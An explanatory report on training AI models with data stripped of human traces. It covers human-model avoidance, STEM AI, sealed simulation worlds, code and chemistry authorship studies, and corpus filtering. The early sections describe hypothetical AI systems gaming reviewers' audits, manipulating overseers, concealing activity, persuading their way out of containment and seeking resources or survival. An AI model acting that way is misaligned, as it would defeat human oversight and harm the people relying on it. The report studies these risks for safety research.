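# Removing human traces from technical training data and checking that they are gone

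## The proposal to train technical AI on data that says nothing about people

A machine learning model acquires most of its abilities from examples. Its developers assemble a corpus, a large body of text, code, images or measurements, and train the model on it. The model predicts part of an example, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual content. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next prediction is slightly closer. A large model has billions of parameters. A language model learns to predict the next word this way. After enough rounds, the parameters hold whatever regularities in the corpus helped with prediction.

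Many of those regularities concern people. People wrote the text, usually for other people, so a good way to predict it is to learn what writers tend to believe, what they want and how they try to persuade readers. An AI system can learn this without being explicitly taught psychology. The result is a *human model*, which is whatever inside the system lets it predict what people think, want or do.

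A few AI safety researchers have asked whether a system could do valuable technical work without learning about people. They would train it on a *technical corpus*, meaning data about mathematics, science, engineering or code, and remove every *human trace*, meaning any feature of the data that carries information about the people who made it, chose it or will use it. Some versions also withhold *deployment information*, which covers how, where, by whom and for what purpose the trained system will be used. Such a system might prove theorems or design molecules without having any information about the people who read its answers. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to build and audit such a corpus. So far, most discussion of the idea has been in essays and forum posts, and the relevant evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

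### The independent audit

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the fullest case for leaving people out. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Their position was unusual in their field. Most schemes for making AI do what people want have the system learn those wants from human choices, ratings or approval, and so build in a human model from the start.

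Their argument depends on distinguishing what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it. One such procedure is a reviewer's approval, which relies on limited time and information and can be wrong. A human model, as Kumar and Garrabrant use the term, captures the judging procedure but not the reflective preference behind it.

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They don't fully trust it, so they first test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs seem sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends on how the system came to produce designs that look good. If it has no information about human judgment, the designs probably look good because they are good, but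 if it has that information, it may be producing whatever reviewers approve of.

They make the point in words, but Bayes' rule shows how it works. Let $G$ mean that a design is good and $L$ that it looks good to the reviewers. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid L)}{P(\neg G\mid L)}=\frac{P(L\mid G)}{P(L\mid \neg G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}.$$

The review changes the odds only through the first fraction on the right. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good and that good ones pass review 90% of the time. If bad designs pass only by accident, 5% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a design is good to 18 to 1, or about 95%. But if the system searches for designs that reviewers like until its bad designs also pass 90% of the time, the odds after a pass are still 1 to 1, so the same review work no longer helps to tell good designs from bad ones.

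Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with teaching to the test. A student's exam score reflects knowledge of the subject if they studied the material, but if they studied past papers, it reflects skill at exams, and a higher score may have less to do with the subject.

They also state the worry in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much one learns about one quantity by observing another. They write that when a system models humans, the mutual information between its outputs and the auditing process goes up, and the audit is less independent. This is a bit too coarse if taken literally. A competent reviewer approves of good designs, so the outputs of a system that produced excellent designs without any human model would also correlate with the reviewer's approval. Information about the reviewer's *mistakes* is what ruins an audit. Garrabrant said in 2021 that he did not mean mutual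 information as the test of whether a system models humans, and that the right concept might not exist yet.

Avoiding human models doesn't make the audit perfectly independent either. If the engineers reject a flawed design, adjust the system and try again, over many rounds they select for systems whose flaws escape them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They expect it to be much weaker than the same pressure acting inside the system, which operates far more often. That seems right for a handful of rounds, but less obviously so if a developer automates the process and runs it thousands of times.

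### Manipulation, bugs and the remaining reasons

The audit argument applies to the designs a system hands over and also to anything else it might do that people would object to. Kumar and Garrabrant give the examples of breaking into supposedly secure systems, concealing activity and manipulating people outright. A good psychological model makes all of these easier because it helps the system predict what mistakes its overseers will make, what they will overlook and how they will react. They write that, in the space of possible designs, a system that models humans accurately is very close to one that uses the model to manipulate them.

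The argument is stronger for manipulation than for break-ins. Many security holes are technical errors, which a model could learn about from a technical corpus that contains a lot of code. Removing information about people from the data would weaken attacks that rely on tricking an administrator, but it would do much less against attacks that rely on a memory bug.

Kumar and Garrabrant treat manipulation as part of a broader risk from bugs. Even a correct theory of safe AI might be implemented incorrectly, and they would prefer that the faulty system knew little about what people value. In their simple example, a flipped sign makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, which does less damage if the objective was about abstract puzzles than if it was about human welfare. A related worry is that if a system cares about human values and has an accurate description of them, a hostile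 party can extort it by threatening those values.

Two further reasons get less weight. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses as "mind crime". A system that models people may also develop goal-pursuing parts of its own, since people pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think this second effect is real but small.

The two base none of this on experiments, and they say their reasons are not meant to be decisive. They also list difficulties: even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it, it is hard to say what a useful task is without referring to people, and copying aspects of human thinking may be the best way to get good performance. They conclude that a project should decide early whether to model humans, because human modeling should be done very well or not at all. They touch on training data in passing,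 saying that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

### STEM AI

A year later, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a concrete version of the idea, called "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), citing Kumar and Garrabrant's essay on why avoiding human models could be valuable. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. During training, they would use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a model's internal computation, to check that this computation does not involve anything outside the model's sandbox, the closed set of problems it works on.

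The second part matters because Hubinger does not expect the restriction on data to be enough. He doubts that the training objective would be safe if a model optimized it perfectly. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably have reason to pursue things like resources and its own survival, since these help with almost any goal, and this would put it in conflict with people. He hopes that actual training never produces such a solver, because the model never considers anything beyond the problems it is given.

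However, Hubinger notes that a model that considers only its sandbox could still build other models that consider what lies outside it. For example, a system working only on a hard search problem might write a program to do the searching. An inspector could find nothing but mathematics in the system and still have to worry about the program. Hubinger suggests that developers could either try to prevent the trained model from running any goal-directed search of its own or make sure that any such search is *myopic*, meaning that it picks each output by a fixed standard and ignores the later consequences. He is not sure which approach is correct. He suggests that the absence of human models might make either one easier to enforce, since modeling an agent tends to make a system more agent-like.

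He thinks that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, along with cures for major diseases. In 2020 he left open how well machine learning on technical problems would scale compared with language modeling.

Hubinger's most serious reservation is that STEM AI could not help developers make the next advanced AI safe. He says it is the only one of his eleven proposals that cannot do alignment work at all, because its safety comes from not modeling people, and aligning an AI with people requires thinking about them. A STEM AI could therefore speed up the development of powerful systems without improving the understanding of how to control them. As a partial solution, he considers using it to develop whole brain emulation, the running of a scanned human brain on a computer, but he doubts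 that this would work or help much. It also fits the proposal poorly, because few kinds of scientific data contain more human traces than data about human brains.

The sketch doesn't settle where the abstract problems would come from, or how anyone would establish that they carry no information about their authors.

### Sealed worlds, before and after

The philosopher David Chalmers had discussed some of these ideas in 2010, starting from containment. In what he called a "leakproof" singularity, researchers create advanced AI inside a simulated world and let nothing out until they have judged it safe. Chalmers recognized that a perfect seal is impossible or pointless, because people have to observe the system to get any use out of it, and observing it lets information out. If the system can communicate and understands human psychology, it can very likely persuade someone to release it.

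Chalmers therefore argued that to keep a system from escaping, researchers must keep information from reaching it. They should not talk to the system or give it human texts, from which a sufficiently capable system could easily model much of our psychology. They should even minimize quirks in the design of the simulated world, since a quirk is evidence about the designer. Chalmers thought that a system far beyond human intelligence would find such evidence anyway. He called the leakproof world an unattainable ideal, though still worth approximating with early and weaker systems.

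Jacob Cannell's "simbox", from *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), also seals agents in a simulated world, but it withholds almost the opposite information. The agents grow up in low-technology societies, perhaps with magic in place of machinery, and lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. They have language and culture, and they interact constantly. The simbox is meant to test whether a given design of mind turns out altruistic when it gains power over others. The agents must not know that anyone is judging them, because good behavior would then prove little. A simbox therefore removes information about deployment and keeps human-like social understanding, while STEM AI removes the social understanding and keeps the science. A claim that an AI lacks one kind of knowledge is no evidence that it lacks the other. Cannell's agents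 are also not meant for technical work and would be no use for it.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, set the strictest condition on the data in a short post, *Side-channels*. He argues that developers can prevent a task-specific AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if they meet two requirements. First, they must take ordinary computing precautions to keep the physical machine from leaking information, by denying the AI access to clocks, networks and randomness and by using error-correcting memory. Second, every training input should be just as likely in an alternate universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI and where atoms obeyed the Bohr model, the early planetary picture of the atom.

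The whimsy hides an exact idea. Write $D$ for the training data, $W$ for our world and $W'$ for the alternate one. The condition is

$$P(D\mid W)=P(D\mid W').$$

If the training data is equally likely whether or not humans built the learner, then by Bayes' rule it leaves the odds of human builders unchanged. Greater intelligence would not help, because the data contains no evidence on the question. A learner might still consider human builders among many other possibilities, but its training would give it no reason to favor that one.

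The condition excludes real chemistry and nearly all of engineering, because their data would look different if atoms obeyed other laws. Pure mathematics could pass if neither the choice nor the wording of the problems reveals who chose them. To hide people but not physics, one could relax the condition by imagining an alternate world with our physics but different builders. That would readmit chemistry in principle, but it would make the condition much harder to check, because every real chemical dataset records what human chemists decided to measure. Dalrymple does not think either of his requirements is met by default.

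### What avoidance gives up

The most developed reply to this proposal comes from Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who debated it with Garrabrant in February 2021. His main point is that a developer who keeps people out of the training process also gives up human oversight of how the system thinks.

The disagreement was about two kinds of feedback. Overseers can score only results, such as whether a proof checks or a simulated bridge stands. This feedback can be fairly independent of human psychology. Overseers can also judge the process, rewarding reasoning they find sound and penalizing reasoning that looks devious. Several leading safety proposals depend on judging the process. In iterated amplification, for instance, a person works through a question with AI assistants, a new model learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, and the cycle repeats. But each judgment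 about the process reflects something about the judge, which the system being trained will learn.

Shah began the conversation thinking that the task mostly determines how much a system models people, whatever the source of the feedback, but his view shifted as it went on. He granted that judging the process might multiply the human information by ten for a physics system, a number he said he had made up. It would hardly matter for a marketing system, because the task already involves so much information about people.

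Garrabrant conceded in return that a system given no guidance on its reasoning has to discover how to reason by something like an evolutionary search, and that the outcome may be alien and hard to understand. He regarded this as a different kind of risk from manipulation and did not claim to know which was worse. But his own case had changed since 2019, and he now cared most about whether an inspector could distinguish acceptable thinking from unacceptable thinking. He guessed that with twenty years of work, people might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of telling a system that models humans to help them from one that models humans to manipulate them. A ban on all human modeling would require inspectors to make only the first distinction.

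Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He also mostly accepted that ignorance of humans is protective in a system somewhat smarter than people, but for a vastly smarter system he found the STEM approach more frightening than the human-feedback route. He argued that such a system, if it had goals, would seek resources and so have a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly and then turn on them. Both Shah and Garrabrant thought the STEM approach unlikely to work as a complete plan. Shah gave the human-feedback route odds more than a hundred times better, while Garrabrant wanted to keep both options open because neither satisfied him.

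Shah's first objection is strong against using a trace-free corpus and then training on human judgments of reasoning, because those judgments would give the model information about people. It is weaker against inspection that never feeds back into training. An auditor who reads a model's internals and writes a report gives the model no information. Information gets through only when someone acts on the report by discarding the model and training another, which is the slow outer loop that Kumar and Garrabrant had already described.

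### Absent from what?

These authors want different things to be absent. Dalrymple's condition is about the data. Kumar and Garrabrant care about what the system knows, and someone would have to read the system's internals to draw Garrabrant's line. Chalmers fears a behavior, the system talking its way out. "No human traces" can therefore be a claim about the data, the system's knowledge or its behavior, and none of these claims implies the others.

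Even if an inspector finds no mention of a person in a corpus, an AI model trained on it could still form a model of humans from what remains, such as the choice of problems. Conversely, a small model trained on signed textbooks may learn to do the sums but learn nothing about the authors, even though the data contains traces of them.

Even if an AI's parameters contain no model of humans when they are inspected, the AI may still behave as if it has one, because it keeps receiving information after training ends. The phrasing of a user's question reveals the user's purpose, expertise and mood, and a good general reasoner begins to build a model of humans from these clues.

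Behavior is the easiest of the three to observe and the easiest to misread. A model that gives blank answers to every question about people may have no internal model of people, or it may have one that the questions failed to draw out or that it conceals. Conversely, a model that has only memorized a sentence about grief can repeat it and seem to understand mourners.

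## What counts as a human trace in technical data

A developer who claims that a corpus holds no human traces needs a way to decide what counts as one. Names and dates are easy to classify. A programmer's preference for one kind of loop is harder, and so is the fact that somebody thought an equation was worth solving.

An exact definition can start from the relaxed form of Dalrymple's condition, which keeps our physics and varies only the people. Let $H$ be the facts about the people who made, chose or will use the data. Let $M$ be the mathematics and physics, and let $F$ be any feature that one can compute from the corpus, such as a word count or the list of theorems in it. Then $F$ is a human trace if, for some pair of possibilities $h$ and $h'$ about the people,

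$$P(F\mid H=h,\,M)\neq P(F\mid H=h',\,M).$$

In other words, $F$ and $H$ have some mutual information even for a reader who already knows all the mathematics and physics. For example, the choice of 7 for an exercise is usually a trace, but the fact that 7 is prime is not, because it is true no matter who writes it down.

A trace can also lie in a combination of features. Suppose one programmer always uses short variable names with tabs and long ones with spaces, while another does the reverse, and both use tabs half the time. An inspector who checked indentation and name length separately would find no difference between the programmers, but the combination distinguishes them perfectly.

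The definition is exact, but nobody can compute it in full because that would require a probability for every kind of being that might have built the corpus. Experimenters instead choose a small, known $H$, such as which of 1,600 programmers wrote a file. This measures how people differ from one another, so a habit that everyone shares, like counting in tens, doesn't help identify the author, though it would be informative to a reader who had never met a human. An authorship experiment can therefore prove that a trace exists, but if it fails, the data may still contain traces.

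### Five layers

It helps to sort traces into layers by how deep they lie in the data. The same definition and layers apply to deployment information if $H$ is redefined as the facts about how the trained system will be used.

| Layer | Human traces | Deployment information |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit mention | Names, word problems about shopping | A prompt template that names a company or the user's job |
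| Metadata | Dates, authors, file paths | Server names, time stamps, hardware references |
| Style | Notation, naming, order of steps | Answer formats, the wording of tool descriptions |
| Selection | Which problems people posed, which molecules they made | Which tools the system gets, which tasks keep coming up |
| Purpose | What the answer is for | What the grader rewards, who receives the output |

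Some technical details look harmless but reveal how a model will be deployed. A tool description that explains how to send an email implies that there are recipients. A grading format that accepts a number to three decimal places within ten seconds implies an automatic checker with a time limit, and a setting for a particular graphics card reveals the hardware and roughly the year. The prompt template, the fixed text around each problem, is hard to remove because the model has to receive problems in some form. If developers train with the template they will later use, the model sees part of its deployment during training. A bare format, in which the model receives a formal statement and returns a formal proof, would reveal much less, provided the developers kept using it in deployment.

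The layers overlap. A variable called `customer_price` is a naming habit and also an explicit mention of customers.

### One function, stripped layer by layer

Here is an invented piece of Python that finds the largest square tile that covers a floor without cutting.

```
# tiles.py, M. Okafor, 14 March 2019
# Largest square tile that covers a kitchen floor exactly.
# Customers hate cut tiles!
def biggest_tile(floor_width_cm, floor_length_cm):
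    while floor_length_cm != 0:
        leftover = floor_width_cm % floor_length_cm
        floor_width_cm = floor_length_cm
        floor_length_cm = leftover
    return floor_width_cm

assert biggest_tile(360, 480) == 120
```

A reader learns the writer's name, the date and the trade, and the exclamation mark suggests some exasperation. The reader also learns that people have kitchens, tile them, buy things from each other and dislike certain results.

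Now remove the explicit mentions, which means the two comments about tiles and all the descriptive names:

```
# tiles.py, M. Okafor, 14 March 2019
def f(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        t = a % b
        a = b
        b = t
    return a

assert f(360, 480) == 120
```

The references to customers are gone, but the metadata still contains a name and a date, and the file name still refers to the tiles. Deleting the first line leaves Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

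The style of this version still reveals something about the writer. Python can swap two values in a single line, but this writer used a temporary variable, as C requires, so they may have learned C first. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) shows four C versions of this algorithm, including one that subtracts repeatedly and jumps back with a `goto` and one that calls itself. Replacing the writer's version with a standard one removes most of the individual style. It leaves the English keywords `while` and `return`, which are traces of the people who designed the language. Translating the code into numerical machine instructions would hide those too.

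The selection layer now consists of the choice of algorithm and the test numbers, 360 and 480, which are both multiples of ten. A program drawing whole numbers at random would produce two multiples of ten about once in a hundred pairs, so one such pair shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards a writer who rounds to tens. Five such pairs shift them by a factor of ten billion. Random test values would remove this clue.

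Someone who sees only this function can no longer tell that it was written to cover a floor without cutting tiles, because greatest common divisors are also used to simplify fractions and build ciphers. A reader who knew the usual size of rooms might have guessed the purpose from the old test values and a few hundred similar functions. The only remaining trace is that somebody wanted a greatest common divisor, and no further editing of the function can remove it. Developers would have to change how the function gets into the corpus, for instance by letting a program pick functions at random.

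### Style in source code

A corpus gives a reader far more evidence of who wrote the code than a single function does. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) tried to attribute short code fragments, most of which would not compile alone, to one of 106 programmers. Their classifier was right about 73% of the time when given a single fragment, and 99% of the time when they averaged its outputs over enough fragments from the same account.

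Those programmers may have worked on different things, so the classifier could have picked up topics along with style. Programming contests separate the two better, because everyone solves the same problems. In *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) studied 250 Google Code Jam contestants who had all solved the same nine problems. They trained a classifier on eight solutions from each person, and it identified who wrote the ninth with 95% accuracy. Accuracy was still about 93% with 1,600 contestants, though these people had solved different sets of problems, which may have helped the classifier.

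Much of the signal came from the *abstract syntax tree*, a diagram of how a program's statements and expressions nest inside one another. For a group of 62 programmers, the tree features alone gave 96% accuracy, and all the other features together gave 89%. This explains why cosmetic cleaning had little effect. When Caliskan-Islam's group ran the code of 20 programmers through a commercial tool that scrambles names and comments and strips spaces, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A much more aggressive tool, which turns each function into a small interpreter with its own instruction set, cut accuracy from 96% to 67% on a similar group, but it also made the code unreadable and nine times slower.

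Contestants were easier to identify from their solutions to harder problems. Among those who had solved fourteen problems, the classifier was 95.6% accurate on the seven easier ones and 99.3% accurate on the seven harder ones. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suggest that people find more individual solutions when a task is difficult. If that holds beyond contests, the most valuable examples in a technical corpus may carry the strongest traces of personal style.

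Coding style survives compilation, even though a compiler discards comments, layout and usually variable names when it translates source code into machine instructions. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) identified the right programmer from the compiled program for up to 96% of samples with 100 candidates, and 83% with 600. The code they reconstructed from the machine instructions did not look much like the original, but they could predict the original's features fairly well from the reconstructed features taken together, even where no single feature had survived intact.

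Deliberate disguise works better, at least at first. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) cites work by Brennan and Greenstadt in which hiding one's style or imitating someone else's greatly weakened authorship recognition. Horlboge and colleagues tested what happens when the classifier can adapt. They collected C programs by 30 contestants, so guessing would be right about 3% of the time. With comments and layout removed, two existing classifiers still identified the author 69% and 75% of the time. The researchers then applied thirteen normalization rules, which rename variables and functions, reduce the variety of data types and simplify loops, and accuracy fell to 20% and 15%.

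When the researchers added normalized programs to the classifiers' training data, both classifiers recovered to about 53% accuracy, which suggests that the rules had removed less of the style than the earlier result implied. The test set for that figure mixed original and normalized code, so accuracy on the normalized half alone may be lower. The remaining clues included text strings, the choice of libraries and functions, and the overall structure of the program. The researchers got accuracy down to 6–7% by removing such clues one at a time from the most aggressive tool's code, with the classifiers available to check against. They don't regard this as a solution, because a defender usually doesn't know which classifier to expect.

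They also prove that no procedure can rewrite every program so that no possible classifier could tell who wrote it. Any difference left between two programs that do the same thing could mark the author, so such a procedure would have to turn all equivalent programs into identical text. One could then test whether any two programs are equivalent by rewriting both and comparing the results, but no algorithm can decide that for every pair of programs. The theorem applies to general-purpose programming languages. It does not rule out such a procedure for a corpus in a much more limited formal language, where each function might have one standard form that a program can find.

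These experiments show that information about individuals survives heavy processing of the data. They don't show whether an AI trained on code would build anything like a model of humans from that information. All of the classifiers learned from examples labeled by author, which a model trained on unsigned code would not have. Picking one person out of 1,600 also takes fewer than 11 bits of information and no understanding of psychology.

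### Whose molecule is this?

A model is more likely to pick up an author's style if the style helps with its training task, as it seems to in medicinal chemistry. Blevins and Quigley (2025) named their study *Clever Hans in Chemistry* after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. They worried that models that predict whether a molecule will act on a protein may similarly be recognizing whose molecule it is.

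Blevins and Quigley used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured biological effects, drawn from the scientific literature. They linked each molecule to the author names on the paper that reported it, then kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules. Because papers list many people, some of whom never make a molecule, they treated an author's name as a stand-in for a laboratory.

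The classifier received only the molecule's structure, as a list of 2,048 yes-or-no entries showing which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. Chemists often make dozens of variants of one molecule, so a random division into training and test data would put near-copies on both sides. Blevins and Quigley used a *scaffold split* to prevent this. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the links between them, without the side chains. They put all molecules with the same scaffold on the same side, so the classifier had to recognize an author's work on scaffolds that were not in the training data.

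The classifier's first guess named one of the paper's authors 27% of the time, and its first five guesses included one 60% of the time. Guessing from author frequencies alone would be right 0.03% and 0.15% of the time. On average, a molecule reduced the classifier's uncertainty from the equivalent of roughly 1,800 equally likely authors to about 40. Some authors were barely recognizable, but for one chemist, who makes unusual ring-shaped peptides, the first guess was right for about three quarters of the test molecules.

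In the second stage, Blevins and Quigley trained another model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. They gave it an identifier for the protein and the first classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, with no direct description of the molecule. The study's "simple baseline" is the same kind of model trained on the protein identifier and the molecule's structure, and it lacks the refinements of current drug-discovery models. The scores below are averages over five scaffold splits. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision is higher when a model places active molecules near the top of its list.

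| Information given to the model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Structure and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, structure and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The gap in AUROC between authors and structure is 0.004, and the scores varied by about 0.065 from split to split, so the two are practically level. Blevins and Quigley's explanation is that laboratories have favorite targets. If a molecule looks like the work of a group that has spent years on one receptor, "active" is a good guess for that receptor, even from a model that has learned little chemistry.

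The author-only model may have been predicting activity from ordinary chemistry, because the author probabilities are themselves computed from the structure, and 1,815 numbers can retain much of that information. Blevins and Quigley found that simple classifiers could recover most of the structural entries they tried from the author probabilities, with a typical AUROC of around 0.9. They take this as evidence that style and structure are thoroughly entangled in the published data, but it could equally mean that the author-only model was using a compressed description of the molecule. Memorization may be a smaller problem. They describe one fixed author classifier and five fresh splits for the activity model, so the author classifier had probably trained on some of the molecules in the later tests and could have partly memorized who made them.

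An *author-disjoint split*, which puts all of an author's molecules in either the training data or the test data, would help to separate the explanations. A model that had learned the habits of particular laboratories would lose that advantage on the test set, while one that had learned chemistry should keep most of its accuracy. Blevins and Quigley recommend such splits but report no results with them. The splits would be awkward to build because co-authors would have to go in the same set, and a chain of shared papers can link much of a field.

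For a technical corpus, the first stage provides the stronger result. Deleting every author's name from ChEMBL would not remove the trace, because it is in the molecules themselves. The second stage adds a plausible reason for a model to use the trace, since recognizing a laboratory may improve its predictions. Blevins and Quigley did not test whether a model would group molecules by laboratory without author labels. A model that did so would have learned that certain sources favor certain targets, which is very different from learning how to persuade people.

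### Habit and demand

The chemist-style study can't fully separate human choice from chemistry. An earlier experiment did so by repeating the chemistry with most of the human choice removed. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied a family of metal oxide crystals that form around amines (organic molecules containing nitrogen). The main database of crystal structures held 415 amines in this family, but 70 of them accounted for 79% of the structures. The team's own laboratory notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, students had run nearly all of 557 related reactions at pH 8, following a published example.

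The popular amines worked no better than others in a test of 55 that suppliers sold at similar prices. The team chose 27 popular amines and 28 that were either unpopular or absent from the database, then ran 548 reactions with randomly drawn acidity and amounts. At least one reaction gave a good crystal for 17 of the popular amines and 21 of the others. Cost and availability didn't explain the popularity either, so the most likely remaining explanation was that chemists repeat what they and others have done before.

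The habit also made the models worse. The best classifier the team trained on 467 human-chosen reactions correctly predicted 69% of 110 new outcomes, while the best one trained on 370 random reactions correctly predicted 79%. The test reactions were also random, which favors the second classifier, but the direction of the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove human traces.

Even the random reactions carried a human trace. Jia and colleagues chose the pH for these reactions by sampling from a distribution that peaks at 8, because that was the published value. Anyone with the full list of experiments could recover the chemists' preferred pH from the peak.

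People also select what goes into automated experiments. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 high-throughput experiments, in which laboratories run many small reactions in parallel. Most were difficult reactions that chemists submitted after their first attempts had failed, and the choice of reagents depended partly on cost and availability. The data therefore contains information about which reactions chemists find hard and which reagents they can afford and obtain.

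People's purposes can show up in data as changes over time. *What can reaction databases teach us about Buchwald–Hartwig cross-couplings?* reports a large increase around 2014 in the use of one phosphorus compound, along with certain nitrogen-containing ingredients, in records of a common reaction for joining molecules. The underlying patents show that this happened because companies wanted materials for OLEDs, the light-emitting layers in many screens. A reader with only the reaction table would notice the change but would need other knowledge about what the products do to connect it to screens.

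In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that abstract problems are free of human traces. They point out that one can hardly specify the city transit network without describing its passengers, and that an abstract puzzle reveals more about its designer if someone has tuned it to encode problems that people care about. A commenter in an online discussion of STEM AI similarly argued that the format and range of the problems would probably reveal something about both human technology and human psychology. The commenter still thought such a corpus much safer than unrestricted data, and objected only to the claim that it contains zero information about humans. For example, if every problem in a set can be solved with a page of algebra, the set gives a rough idea of how much algebra its intended solvers can manage.

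An inspector also cannot rely on looking carefully at the data. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported in *Reading Race* that AI models can recognize a patient's race in medical images where human experts cannot see it. This shows that a model can use a trace that is invisible to a specialist. But medical images are pictures of people, so we would expect them to contain information about people, and the result is not evidence of how much such information a table of alloys contains.

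### Three hard cases

A formal proof library is a collection of theorems and proofs in a language that a program can check. The checker accepts any valid proof, whoever wrote it, but the library still contains human traces. Some are easy to delete, such as authors' names, comments and the names of mathematicians in theorem titles, which such libraries usually include. A theorem's truth is not a trace, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the theorem down. But there are infinitely many true theorems, and the library contains those that mathematicians found interesting or needed for something else. The proofs also come in steps of a size that a person can follow. A program could remove much of the style by finding new proofs for every theorem, but the list of theorems would still reflect human interests.

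A table of physical constants may give away more about people, even though it seems further removed from them. Its value for the speed of light, 299,792,458 meters per second, depends on units originally based on the size and rotation of the Earth. Many tables also include standard gravity, 9.80665 meters per second squared, which is close to the acceleration due to gravity at the surface of the authors' planet. The number of digits shows how precisely they could measure, and so roughly when they compiled the table. Ratios without units contain far fewer traces. A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and anyone, human or not, would find the same ratio. A table of such ratios, all cut to four digits, would pass almost every test in this report, but the lack of units would make it less useful to an engineer.

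Arithmetic determines every entry in a list of primes, but a list that stops at the thousandth prime and uses decimal digits still contains two hints that its makers count in tens. A developer could remove both hints by writing the numbers in binary and stopping at a randomly drawn length. The list would still show that somebody wanted a list of primes, which is a human trace by the strict definition, so a yes-or-no test would reject even this list. It is more useful to measure how many bits of information about people a corpus contains, and the list of primes probably contains very few.

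## Removing traces from existing corpora by filtering and rewriting

People have already written down most technical knowledge, so the simplest way to build a technical corpus is to clean existing text. Developers can throw out whole documents, cut words out of the documents they keep, or rewrite the text. The best evidence on the first two methods comes from experiments on keeping language models from learning about biological weapons or medicine. The training data in those experiments still included plenty of ordinary text by and about people, so the results show how well filtering removes a topic, which may not indicate how well it removes human traces.

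### Filtering out a topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filtering experiment from start to finish. It concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Safeguards added after training are easy to remove from such models, so the team tried to keep the models from learning the unwanted knowledge at all. They trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more science in them. The procedure had six steps.

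1. Define the target. The team chose "proxy" knowledge, which is biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. In practice, the definition was a benchmark called WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts.
2. Label examples. They started with 24,453 papers on the target topics and 66,360 on other biology. Most web pages don't look like journal papers, so they also had language models rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and label about 75,000 web documents.
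3. Run a cheap blocklist. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from the target papers, such as "filoviruses". Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the corpus. About 92% of documents in the main phase passed this way, at the cost of a text search.
4. Send the remaining documents to a trained classifier, which scores each chunk of text from 0 to 1. The team removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. In the final phase, this removed about 5% of documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged.
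5. Train a new model from scratch on what is left. The filtered models reread a little of their data, so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.
6. Compare it with a model of the same design trained on the unfiltered corpus. Both had 6.9 billion parameters.

Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. However, the method can't be applied to an existing model, so a new one has to be trained on the filtered corpus, which takes far more computation than the filtering. The team's compute contract for its training runs was $476,000.

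### What the filtered models lost

The table gives O'Brien and colleagues' results for the unfiltered model and three of the filtered ones. Their multiple-choice test leaves out any question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The cloze test never presents the options side by side, and takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Guessing would score 25% on both tests. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge and comprehension.

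| Filter | Target, multiple choice | Target, cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only, both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in the main phase, blocklist and classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier, both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. They stay 9 or 10 points above guessing on multiple choice, but some of that is probably skill at taking tests, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full benchmark. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on the cloze test, so there was little knowledge to remove. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general ability. The higher average in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't evidence that filtering makes models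 better.

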